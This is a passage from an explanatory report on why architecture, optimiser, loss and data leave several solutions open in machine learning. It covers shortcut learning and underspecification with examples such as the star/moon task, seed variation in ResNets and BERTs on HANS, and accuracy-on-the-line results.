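# Why architecture, optimiser, loss and data do not single out the intended solution in machine learning

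## What a solution is, and what makes one a shortcut

In supervised learning, a program learns to predict labels from inputs by training on examples that are already correctly labelled. A spam filter, for example, learns from emails that people have sorted. Training, rather than a programmer, produces the rule that connects an email to its label, and the developers check that rule on sorted emails they had set aside. Several quite different rules can fit the same examples and pass the same check, but the developers usually want only one of them.

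The training data, architecture, loss function and optimiser all shape the rule a model learns. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows all four in a toy experiment where the task is to tell pictures of a star from pictures of a moon.

The training data are 4,000 images, half of stars and half of moons, each a white shape on a canvas of 200 by 200 pixels. The architecture is the layout of the network, which determines the functions the network can compute. This one is a fully connected network with three layers of 1,024 units. Each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of all 40,000 pixels, so that layer alone has about 41 million adjustable numbers, called weights. Each later layer does the same with the outputs of the previous layer, and two final units give the scores for "star" and "moon".

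The loss function measures how wrong a prediction is. Geirhos and colleagues used the standard one for classification, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. It is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and it grows without limit as the probability shrinks. Training tries to make the average over the $n$ examples small:

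$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_w(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label and $w$ the weights. The optimiser is the procedure that changes the weights to bring this number down. It takes a batch of images (100 at a time in this case), works out which small change to the weights would lower the loss, makes the change and moves on to the next batch. Five passes over the 4,000 images come to 200 such steps. Chance enters as well: the weights start at random values, and training normally takes the images in random order. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, so two runs that differ only in their seed start from different places and may end with different networks.

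To check the result, the makers normally split their examples at random before training and keep one part back as a test set. Because the split is random, training and test examples come from the same distribution, and the test is called i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed"). In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) compare passing an i.i.d. test to a contract about average performance on future data from that same distribution. The contract does not cover data from anywhere else, which requires an o.o.d. (out-of-distribution) test, whose examples differ systematically from the training data.

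### From all rules to the intended one

Once training has fixed the weights, the network is a function that assigns a label to every possible image. Geirhos and colleagues call this function a decision rule. The rule labels all $2^{40,000}$ black-and-white images of the size in question, including the vast majority that look nothing like a star or a moon, but training compares the labels with the correct ones for only 4,000 images.

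Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four nested classes. The widest contains every rule. In a task of telling stars from moons, the rule "say star whenever there is a white pixel" belongs only to this class, because moons have white pixels too.

The rules that fit the training data lie inside it. Many of these are useless, as a thought experiment from Poole and Mackworth's textbook section *Learning Issues* (2023) shows. Their agent P assumes that the negative examples it has seen are the only negative ones, and agent N assumes the same about the positive ones. In the star task, P labels the 2,000 moon images in the training set "moon" and everything else "star", while N labels the 2,000 star images in the training set "star" and everything else "moon". Both get all 4,000 training images right but disagree about every other image. The training data can't rule out either of them,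 so a learner that rejects both must do so because of its inductive bias, which is everything besides the training examples that makes it prefer one fitting rule to another. The idea goes back to a 1980 definition by Tom Mitchell, which Gordon and desJardins used as the starting point for their survey of the subject.

An i.i.d. test rules out P and N, because each would get only about half of a fresh batch right. The rules that pass make up the next class. This report calls them solutions, meaning rules that do well on the task as trained and tested. The innermost class contains the intended solution, the rule the makers want. A shortcut is a rule that passes the i.i.d. test but fails under changed conditions where the intended solution still works.

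### What the network learned about stars and moons

At least three rules for the star task pass the i.i.d. test. One goes by shape. Another counts white pixels, because the moons are smaller than the stars. The third goes by position, because Geirhos and colleagues placed every training star in the top right or bottom left quarter of the canvas and every moon in the top left or bottom right. I.i.d. test images follow the same pattern, so all three rules do well on them. To tell the rules apart, one has to break one regularity at a time:

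| Rule | I.i.d. test | Positions randomised | Sizes randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | passes | passes | passes |
| Number of white pixels | passes | passes | fails |
| Position | passes | fails | passes |

People asked to do this task go by shape, but the fully connected network did not. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images and easily classified new images of the same kind. When Geirhos and colleagues scattered 1,000 stars and 1,000 moons over the whole canvas, its accuracy fell to 51.0%.

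That figure is more informative than most drops in accuracy. Moving a star doesn't change its shape or size, so a network that relied on either would have kept nearly all of its score. A network that relied only on position should correctly classify the half of the stars that land in "star" quarters and the half of the moons that land in "moon" quarters, for an accuracy of 50%. The observed result is within about a point of that, which suggests that shape and size contributed almost nothing. The position rule is also very simple to compute from pixels. It adds up the white pixels in the two star quarters, subtracts those in the two moon quarters, and classifies the image as a star if the result is positive. The experiment is only a demonstration. It gives one figure for this network, with no measure of how much the result varies between seeds, and a network with a different architecture,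 a convolutional one, kept its score when the positions changed.

A more recent and larger experiment repeats the pattern with symbols instead of pictures. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to label strings of brackets as true or false. In the training set of a million strings, every true string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, while every false string failed both conditions. A model could therefore label every training string correctly by either counting the brackets or checking the nesting. The two rules give different answers for strings such as ")(", which has equal numbers of each bracket but in the wrong order, and the training set contained no such strings.

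All 270 models scored at least 99% on the i.i.d. test, but they fell into groups on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order. Some labelled nearly all of these strings true, as the counting rule requires, while others labelled most of them false, as nesting requires. A small third group went by the first bracket alone. That heuristic mislabels half of the false training strings, yet these models were almost always right on strings like those in training, so they must have treated the two kinds of string differently. The rules that pass the i.i.d. test therefore include patchworks of different behaviours as well as simple rules like "shape" and "position".

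### Intended by whom?

Geirhos and colleagues say that the choice of intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". Suppose someone had wanted a position detector and had used stars and moons only as markers. The images, labels, network and 51.0% result could all be the same, but shape would be the shortcut, and the network would have learned what its maker wanted. In the bracket experiment, Li and colleagues likewise count "false" as the correct answer for their o.o.d. strings because they take nesting as the standard. If counting were the standard, the models that score near 0% would score near 100% with the same weights.

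Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, make the point with a more natural task, sorting photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so the background predicts the label. The background is irrelevant if the task is to recognise the bird, but if the task is to recognise the habitat, the bird is irrelevant instead. Following common usage, a core feature is a property of the input that the intended solution uses, and a spurious feature is one that predicts the label in training but not reliably in use. Whether a feature is core or spurious therefore depends on the intended task and the conditions of use as well as on the photographs.

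Formal definitions do not all cover the same cases. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) counts a feature as spurious when it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks during training, but carries no such information in use. This definition fits a skin-lesion classifier, cited by D'Amour and colleagues, that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, so a model that ignores the ink could lose some accuracy on the training distribution. The stars and moons example falls outside the definition, because shape alone determines the label and position adds no information. The network could have ignored position without losing accuracy, but it used position instead of shape. Such cases are more puzzling, because a conflict between scoring well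 and following the intended rule cannot explain them.

Older names for the phenomenon include "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was responding to its trainer's involuntary body language. Geirhos and colleagues recount a secondhand anecdote about laboratory rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colours of its walls, until the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint.

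The old names are still used because the problem persists. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech recordings, reports that earlier researchers covered the lungs in chest X-rays and found that some COVID-19 classifiers performed just as well.

### Ruling a solution out, or only making it less likely

A part of the training setup can impose a hard constraint, which makes a rule impossible to represent or keep, or a soft preference, which makes a rule harder or easier to reach without excluding any. Textbooks have long made a similar distinction between "restriction bias" and "preference bias".

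Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates the difference with curve fitting. Suppose that the task is to draw a curve through some points. One can insist on a polynomial of order two. That is a hard constraint, since such a curve bends only one way, and no amount of data will make it follow points that rise, fall and rise again. Alternatively, one can allow a polynomial of order fifteen and add a penalty to the loss that grows with the order of each term:

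$$\text{loss} = \text{data fit} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

where $w_j$ is the coefficient of $x^j$. If the points lie on a straight line, many curves of order fifteen pass through all of them, but the penalty favours the line. If the points really do wiggle, the gain in fit outweighs the penalty and the curve wiggles too. This is a soft preference, and enough data of the right kind can override it.

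The difference between excluding a solution and making it less likely matters most when the data fit more than one solution. If stars and moons always appear in their own quarters, the data provide no evidence against the position rule, so if the architecture can represent both position and shape, soft preferences have to decide between them. It can be hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether a solution was excluded or only made less likely. None of the 90 one-layer models that Li and colleagues trained learned the nesting rule, whatever the seed. One layer of that size may be unable to represent the rule, or training may never find it, and we can't tell which from the number of failures. The following sections examine which solutions each of the four components excludes and which it only makes less likely.

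### The claim

In *Shortcuts*, a 2020 magazine version of their paper in The Gradient, Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen, Robert Geirhos and Claudio Michaelis wrote that data, architecture, optimiser and loss function limit the solutions a model can learn, but often leave more than one. D'Amour and colleagues similarly call a whole training pipeline underspecified when it could produce many models with equally good i.i.d. scores.

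Jacobsen, Geirhos and Michaelis say that, since position and shape are both valid solutions under the setup, nobody has grounds to expect the network to favour either. Taken literally, this seems too strong. The network in their own example came to rely on position about as completely as its score could show, and according to the original paper, the four components make some solutions much easier to learn than others. So there are evidently reasons why a given network favours one solution. A more defensible reading is that those reasons need not have anything to do with what the makers wanted, which in the star experiment appears nowhere in the images, the labels or the loss. Whether some ordinary feature of training might still favour the intended solution depends on what each component does.

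## Underspecification: many models that pass the same test

A training pipeline returns one model, but it could have returned others. D'Amour and colleagues build their definition of underspecification on those alternatives. The architecture supplies a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions. Each function $f$ in the class has a risk, which is its average loss $\ell$ on fresh examples from the training distribution $P$:

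$$\mathrm{risk}_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

The functions whose risk is close to the lowest possible form a subset, $\mathcal{F}^*$. This is roughly the class of solutions from the previous section, with "does well" expressed as a number. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many members of $\mathcal{F}^*$.

That is harmless as long as the models in $\mathcal{F}^*$ behave alike wherever people use them. When they don't, an i.i.d. test can't help choose between them, because it estimates risk and they hardly differ in risk. A pipeline that selects only on risk will return one of them without regard to how it will behave in use, though not necessarily with equal probability for each. $\mathcal{F}^*$ may well contain the intended solution, but the pipeline may still return a different model.

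### Two epidemics with the same beginning

The simplest example that D'Amour and colleagues give has only two adjustable numbers. It is the SIR model from epidemiology, which divides a population of $N$ people into the susceptible, the infected and the recovered. The numbers of susceptible people $S$ and infected people $I$ change over time as follows:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S - \frac{I}{D}$$

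Here $\beta$ is the transmission rate, the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. The learner fits $\beta$ and $D$ to counts of infected people from the start of an epidemic, then has to forecast the later counts.

At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and the second equation reduces to

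$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I$$

Infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. The early counts determine this difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. The growth rate is 0.2 a day both when $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ ($0.3 - 0.1$) and when $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$ ($0.7 - 0.5$). In a city of a million people that starts with ten infections, both pairs of values give about 550 infected people on day 20.

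After that they part. Infections peak when $dI/dt = 0$, which happens once $S$ has fallen to $N/R$, where $R = \beta D$ is the number of people whom one early case infects over the whole illness. Dividing the second equation by the first gives $dI/dS = -1 + N/(RS)$. Integrating that from the start, where $S \approx N$ and $I \approx 0$, down to $S = N/R$ gives the share of the population that is infected at the peak:

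$$\frac{I_{\text{peak}}}{N} = 1 - \frac{1 + \ln R}{R}$$

| | $\beta$ | $D$ | Early growth per day | $R$ | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long illness | 0.3 | 10 days | 0.2 | 3 | about 30% |
| Short illness | 0.7 | 2 days | 0.2 | 1.4 | about 4.5% |

For the city, that is the difference between 300,000 and 45,000 people ill at once. Any value of $D$ fits the early counts if $\beta = 0.2 + 1/D$, which gives $R = 1 + 0.2D$, so the forecast peak can be anywhere from almost nobody to almost everybody.

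Since the loss is the same all along this line of pairs, the pair the search finds depends on where it begins. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, which starts from a guess and adjusts it in small steps until the fit stops improving. Changing only the initial guess for $D$ produced a wide range of forecasts. They had generated the data from the same model they were fitting, so the true parameters were among the pairs the search could have found, and they fitted as well as any others. Epidemiologists get around the problem with information from outside the infection counts, such as clinical data on how long patients stay infectious.

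### Neighbouring ideas

In the epidemic example, choosing the right answer does not worsen the fit, but in some other failures it does. The skin-lesion classifier, for example, might have lost i.i.d. accuracy by ignoring the surgical ink. D'Amour and colleagues call a failure structural when the best i.i.d. predictor has to use the spurious feature. Structural failures should produce the same defects in every model from the same pipeline, whereas underspecification allows those models to differ. Under underspecification, developers can also forbid the use of a spurious feature without losing i.i.d. accuracy, which is not possible when the failure is structural.

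Underspecification, in the sense that matters here, requires models that behave differently, not just many weight settings with equally low loss. Reordering the units in a layer of 1,024, together with their connections, changes the weights but leaves the function exactly the same. No test could distinguish the two versions, and the difference doesn't matter. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, makes the corresponding point about transformers, whose layers contain several parallel components called attention heads, arranged in an arbitrary order. Trott looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding word or word fragment in nine seeds each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models released for research. Such heads appeared at about the same stage of training in every seed, but their positions varied considerably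 more. Comparing weights or positions can therefore make two models look more different than they are, so one has to compare what they do.

Underspecification is related to two older ideas from statistics. A Rashomon set is the set of all models in a class whose loss is within some tolerance of the best. It is named after Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. $\mathcal{F}^*$, when defined by risk, is practically the same set. Predictive multiplicity means that equally good models give conflicting predictions for the same individual, such as a loan applicant. This can happen even within the training distribution. In an experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, two image classifiers, each about 76% accurate, disagreed on 16% of the ordinary test images. In their work on underspecification, they add to these older ideas the questions of which of the equally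 good models a practical pipeline returns and how those models behave on data from elsewhere.

The phrase "could return" is ambiguous in the stars and moons example. A shape rule has as low a risk as the position rule, so it belongs to $\mathcal{F}^*$ if the network can represent it. But if training ended in the position rule every time, one could object that the pipeline could return nothing else. It seems better not to make membership of $\mathcal{F}^*$ depend on how likely training is to reach each member. A pipeline can then be underspecified and still produce the same shortcut on every run.

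### Fifty copies of an image classifier

Nobody can list the members of $\mathcal{F}^*$ for a deep network, so D'Amour and colleagues sample a few by training the same network several times with different random seeds. They confirm that the models have nearly equal i.i.d. scores, then run o.o.d. tests, which they call stress tests. If the scores vary much more on a stress test, the pipeline did not determine the behaviour it measures. They also check whether the models with slightly better i.i.d. scores do better on the stress test, because that would mean the models were not equal to begin with.

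In one test of this kind, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, on ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand categories. The copies differed only in their seed. The researchers also fine-tuned (trained further) 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on some 300 million images. These copies differed in their seed and in how the starting weights for fine-tuning were set. The stress tests used ImageNet test images, artificially degraded at the strongest setting, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and arrangements. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in parentheses, in percentage points.

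| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (i.i.d.) | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNets' accuracies were spread more than twenty times as widely on pixelated images as on the i.i.d. test. I.i.d. accuracy did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the degraded images. It was a somewhat better predictor for BiT on ObjectNet, with a rank correlation of 0.47 (1 would mean identical rankings).

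Pixelation lowered the average ResNet's accuracy by 56 points, and even a copy two standard deviations above the mean would get only about 25% of the pixelated images right. The cause of this failure is common to nearly all the networks, and the seed only changes how badly they fail. On ObjectNet, the shared drop is even larger relative to the spread. Retraining therefore detects underspecification but doesn't explain most of the drop, which could come from an inductive bias that all the copies share or from the degraded images containing less information. D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative because it varies only one of many arbitrary choices and samples only a small part of $\mathcal{F}^*$.

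### Medical models

D'Amour and colleagues applied the same protocol to medicine, with less dramatic but more practical results. They trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting weights at the fine-tuning stage. The training photographs came from four types of camera. The models' accuracy varied more on photographs from a fifth type than on the standard test set. Accuracy varies more by chance on small test sets, and the fifth camera's had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set. But a statistical comparison that allowed for the difference in size still found the extra variation (one-sided $p = 0.007$).

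Two of the ten models also differed in calibration, which is how closely a model's predicted risk matches how often patients with that predicted risk have the disease. Their calibration was nearly identical on the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the fifth. A hospital using the fifth camera could get reliable or misleading risk estimates, depending on the random seed used in training.

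A parallel experiment with ten classifiers of skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could explain most of this. The variation looked systematic ($p = 0.03$) only for type IV on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step scale of skin colour, and D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory.

The share of variation between training runs that comes from using a finite test set depends on the model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) measured it for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, by fine-tuning a smaller and a larger version 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller version's error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, compared with an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited test set. For the larger version, the figures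 were 2.24 and 2.08. The chance selection of test examples therefore accounted for over 90% of the variance between the small models and under 15% of that between the large ones. A spread in test scores between seeds is not evidence that the models really differ until the test set has been ruled out as its source.

D'Amour and colleagues examined which signals a model relied on to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. The records contain signs of the patient's condition, such as blood values, but also traces of hospital routine. For example, staff usually take blood in the morning and test patients they are worried about at other times. The team trained 15 networks, five seeds for each of three architecture variants, and then altered the test records by shifting the time of day and removing blood tests that have no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied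 more between networks. Two networks that differed only in their seed mostly changed their decisions for different patients or at different times.

In a preliminary follow-up, a network trained without timestamps did just as well on the i.i.d. test. Relying on time of day was therefore unnecessary for doing well on the test, which distinguishes underspecification from a structural conflict.

Linear models can be underspecified too. A polygenic risk score is a linear formula that predicts a trait from many genetic variants. Neighbouring variants tend to occur together, so geneticists group them into clusters and use one variant to represent each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for eye pressure that used different representatives. The scores performed about equally well on British people like those in the training data, but their performance varied far more on people of other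 backgrounds. A score's rank in the first group barely predicted its rank in the second (a correlation of 0.135), probably because a variant with no effect of its own can stand in for its neighbour only where the two tend to occur together.

### A hundred BERTs

Language tasks show more clearly what models have learned, because researchers can write sentences that test for a particular rule. To measure reliance on gender stereotypes, D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained the large version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times per task, producing 100 models for each task. In one task, the models scored how similar two sentences are. The researchers compared, for example, the score for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with the score for "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking". A model with no gendered association gives both pairs the same score. Across many professions,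 the researchers correlated the difference between the two scores with the actual share of workers who are women.

The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the seed. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of system, so changing the seed made about as much difference as changing the system. Yet the models were almost equally good at the tasks, and their accuracy was only weakly related to their reliance on gender. Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained copy tended to resemble one another, so the pre-training seed still had an effect after fine-tuning.

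McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found an even wider spread in an earlier experiment, reported in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the smaller BERT on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

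On the i.i.d. test, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a test set that targets shortcuts for this task. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence entails any other sentence made up of the same words. This often works in MNLI but fails for pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped in this way, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. Guessing would give 50%, so most of the copies were following the shortcut much of the time, but to very different degrees.

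*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later evidence that the 100 models had learned different rules rather than stronger and weaker versions of one. When researchers sorted the models by their scores on the word-overlap questions, they got essentially the same two groups as when they sorted them by loss basin. A basin is a region of weight settings where one can move between models without passing through settings of high loss. The models that used sentence structure lay in one basin and those that treated a sentence as a bag of words lay in another. Separate basins could in principle hold copies of the same function with the units reordered, but these models also behaved differently. The bracket-labelling transformers of the previous section fell into groups in a similar way.

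McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima that attract the model equally, so small chance differences determine which one it reaches. As a remedy, they propose stronger inductive biases or training data that cover more of the language. Their explanation fits the word-overlap questions, but it fits the other five HANS categories much less well, because the models performed fairly consistently on those.

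Seeds still matter in models newer than BERT. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recogniser with two billion parameters six times on 460 hours of clean audiobook recordings. Every run started from identical weights, so the seed could act only through the order of the data, through dropout (which randomly switches off units during training) and perhaps through small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic. The share of words the models got wrong differed by 0.04 percentage points on new audiobook recordings and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection. The run that did best on the new audiobook recordings did worst on Common Voice. On a third test set, error rates for Black speakers, whom the system served worst, differed by 4.68 points between seeds.

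Ginjala and colleagues also trained a version with eight billion parameters, using three seeds instead of six. Its error rates on Common Voice spanned 2.66 points, though fewer seeds tend to give a narrower range anyway. With 960 hours of more varied recordings, the seed mattered much less for most of their fairness measures, but it still mattered for some. Quantity alone can't explain this, because going from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings had increased the differences between seeds.

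### Accuracy on the line

All these experiments compare near-copies of one model, and comparisons between very different models look far more orderly. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's o.o.d. accuracy against its i.i.d. accuracy. They rescaled both axes with the probit function, which turns a percentage into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

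On many datasets, the points lie almost exactly on a straight line. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear function of the other explains. It was 0.997 for 1,060 classifiers of small images when the o.o.d. test came from a later attempt to recreate the dataset, and 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models in a similar comparison. It was still 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years, scored on the region where each model did worst. Larger models, longer training and more data from the same source moved a model along the line but not off it. O.o.d. accuracy was usually lower than i.i.d. accuracy, by a predictable amount.

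If this held everywhere, underspecification would hardly matter for average accuracy, since a developer could choose the model with the best i.i.d. score and expect the best o.o.d. score too. Miller and colleagues offer a theory of when to expect it. Suppose that there are two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and that the inputs for each form a round, bell-shaped cloud in $d$ dimensions with its centre at $y\mu$ and a spread of $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has the accuracy

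$$\mathrm{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve, whose inverse is the probit function. Now shrink the distance between the clouds by a factor $a$, push their centres by an amount $b$ in a random direction $\Delta$, and multiply their spread by $c$. The new accuracy is

$$\mathrm{acc}' = \Phi\!\left(\frac{a\,\theta^\top \mu + b\,\theta^\top \Delta}{c\,\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

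In a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any vector chosen without knowledge of it. The term with $\Delta$ therefore nearly vanishes, and what remains is a straight line on probit axes:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}') \approx \frac{a}{c}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc})$$

With $a = 0.7$ and $c = 1$, every linear classifier that is 95% accurate before the shift is about 87.5% accurate after it, and every one that is 90% accurate before the shift is about 81.5% accurate after it.

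The argument assumes that the shift is independent of the model. Miller and colleagues point out that the line can break down if an adversary who knows the models chooses $\Delta$. D'Amour and colleagues analyse such a case for networks of the form $f_W(x) = \theta^\top\sigma(Wx)$, where $\sigma$ is now a simple nonlinear function, the first-layer weights $W$ stay at their random values and training sets only $\theta$. For very large networks, two draws of $W$ give indistinguishable i.i.d. error, but an adversary can find a small shift of the inputs that roughly triples one network's error and barely raises the other's.

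Tests for shortcuts are more targeted than a random shift but less targeted than an adversary's attack. The experimenters who scattered the stars and moons over the canvas chose a change that would break a rule based on position, but they did so without looking at the network's weights. A faithful recreation of a dataset, by contrast, will probably preserve most of the regularities that a shortcut depends on. A model that recognises waterbirds by the background can stay on the line as long as the new photographs also show waterbirds in front of water.

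The exceptions are consistent with this. In Camelyon17, models look for tumours in tissue samples, and the o.o.d. test samples come from a hospital that is absent from the training data and stains its slides differently. Models with 95% i.i.d. accuracy scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% on the new hospital. Miller and colleagues found that the scatter remained after averaging each model over ten training runs, so random seeds alone can't explain it. The linear relationship between i.i.d. and o.o.d. accuracy also broke down for small images with random noise added to every pixel ($R^2 = 0.44$), but mostly returned when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images ($R^2 = 0.93$).

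Later work has tied the exceptions to spurious features. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports an experiment in which the task was to tell things of the air from things of the land, and the experimenters controlled how well another property, vehicle or animal, predicted the label. The stronger this spurious correlation, the more the line bent. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), models with better i.i.d. accuracy had worse o.o.d. accuracy when the training data had a spurious feature and enough wrong labels. This happened both on handwritten digits with misleading colours and on satellite images. On the satellite images, the usual positive relation held if training stopped before the model had fitted the wrong labels.

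### What each kind of evidence measures

Even where the line holds, o.o.d. accuracy can vary a good deal between seeds. An $R^2$ of 0.995 leaves 0.5% of the variance unexplained, so the typical distance from the line is about 7% of the overall spread ($\sqrt{0.005} \approx 0.07$). That spread was large because Miller and colleagues deliberately included very good and very bad models. If o.o.d. accuracy had a standard deviation of 20 points across all the models, the scatter around the line could still be 1.4 points, although this is only a rough guide because they fitted the line on probit axes. The 50 ResNets sit at almost the same point on the horizontal axis, so the visible variation between them is scatter around the line.

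The line predicts how o.o.d. accuracy changes when someone replaces a poor model with a good one, whereas retraining measures how much models with equally good i.i.d. scores still differ. A developer who has raised the i.i.d. score as far as possible is choosing among such models.

Models with similar average accuracy can also behave differently. Pairs of ResNets seldom differed by more than half a point in overall accuracy on ObjectNet, but they gave different answers to 51% of its images. Some of those disagreements were between two wrong answers, since the models were wrong about three times in four. Still, overall accuracy is a poor guide to which images a given model will get right.

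*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) proposes a way to study differences between language models that i.i.d. accuracy doesn't explain. The method takes a model's scores on several o.o.d. tests, subtracts from each the part that i.i.d. performance predicts, and correlates the remainders. D'Amour and colleagues had compared tests among their 100 large BERTs, whose i.i.d. scores were already nearly equal. They found that a model's result on one test usually did little to predict its result on another, unless both tests targeted the same weakness. Checking a model on one well-chosen o.o.d. test therefore doesn't show how it behaves in other respects.

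### Do language models converge?

A language model that predicted text perfectly would have no freedom left: for every context, it would give each possible next word its true probability, and so would every other perfect model. One might therefore expect better models to become more alike. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tested this on five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five seeds each. For a context $c$, they measured how far apart two models $p$ and $q$ are by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of their predictions for the next token (a word or part of a word) $s$:

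$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_s p(s \mid c)\,\log\frac{p(s \mid c)}{q(s \mid c)}$$

This is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities move further apart. The researchers averaged it over pairs of seeds and 4,662 tokens of text the models had not trained on.

Untrained models all assign nearly equal probability to every token, so the models started out alike. Up to about step 256 of training, they learned how common each token is and became more alike. From then until about step 2,000, they began to use context and diverged sharply, even though all of them were getting better at prediction. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, and the larger the model, the faster this happened. The smallest models ended up roughly as far apart as they had been before training. Models agreed most on frequent tokens and on function words such as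 "the", but on rare tokens they finished further apart than they had started.

This is good evidence that scale reduces arbitrary differences, but the text came from the same collection as the training data, so the main result concerns agreement on i.i.d. examples, where even the 100 BERTs mostly agreed. Fehlauer and colleagues did find broadly the same pattern on a test of whether models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, which is closer to an o.o.d. test. 410 million parameters is also very small for a language model today, so if the trend continues, current models should agree much more closely on ordinary text. However, agreement was worst on rare words and unusual contexts, which o.o.d. tests tend to focus on.

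Some parts of grammar come out the same whatever the random seed, at least when the training text displays them fully. In *From Parallels to Divergence*, Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) created 96 artificial languages with different rules for word order and word endings, and generated about four million sentences in each. They trained GPT-2-small, a 2019 language model, three times on each language, changing only the seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. They tested 34 points of grammar by checking whether a model gave a correct sentence a higher probability than a version with one mistake. Averaged over all languages and seeds, the models preferred the correct sentence 88.4% of the time. For the basic order of subject, verb and object, the average was 100.0%, so the seeds can hardly have differed. For the marking of the agent in phrases like "John's destruction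 of the city", it was only 68.7%, and that average doesn't show whether the seeds agreed.

The difference from BERT probably comes more from the data than from the networks. The artificial corpora were generated from complete grammars, so the models saw the correct word order in millions of sentences. MNLI has comparatively few examples that would penalise the word-overlap shortcut, and runs with different seeds gave different results on examples of that kind.

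Models trained with different seeds can also agree without having found the intended solution. One of the shortcuts in HANS makes a model predict that "The senators were helped by the managers" entails "The senators helped the managers." On questions of this type, none of the 100 models that McCoy and colleagues trained scored above 4%, and the spread between their scores was among the smallest in the experiment.

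## Architecture: which solutions it excludes and which it only makes harder

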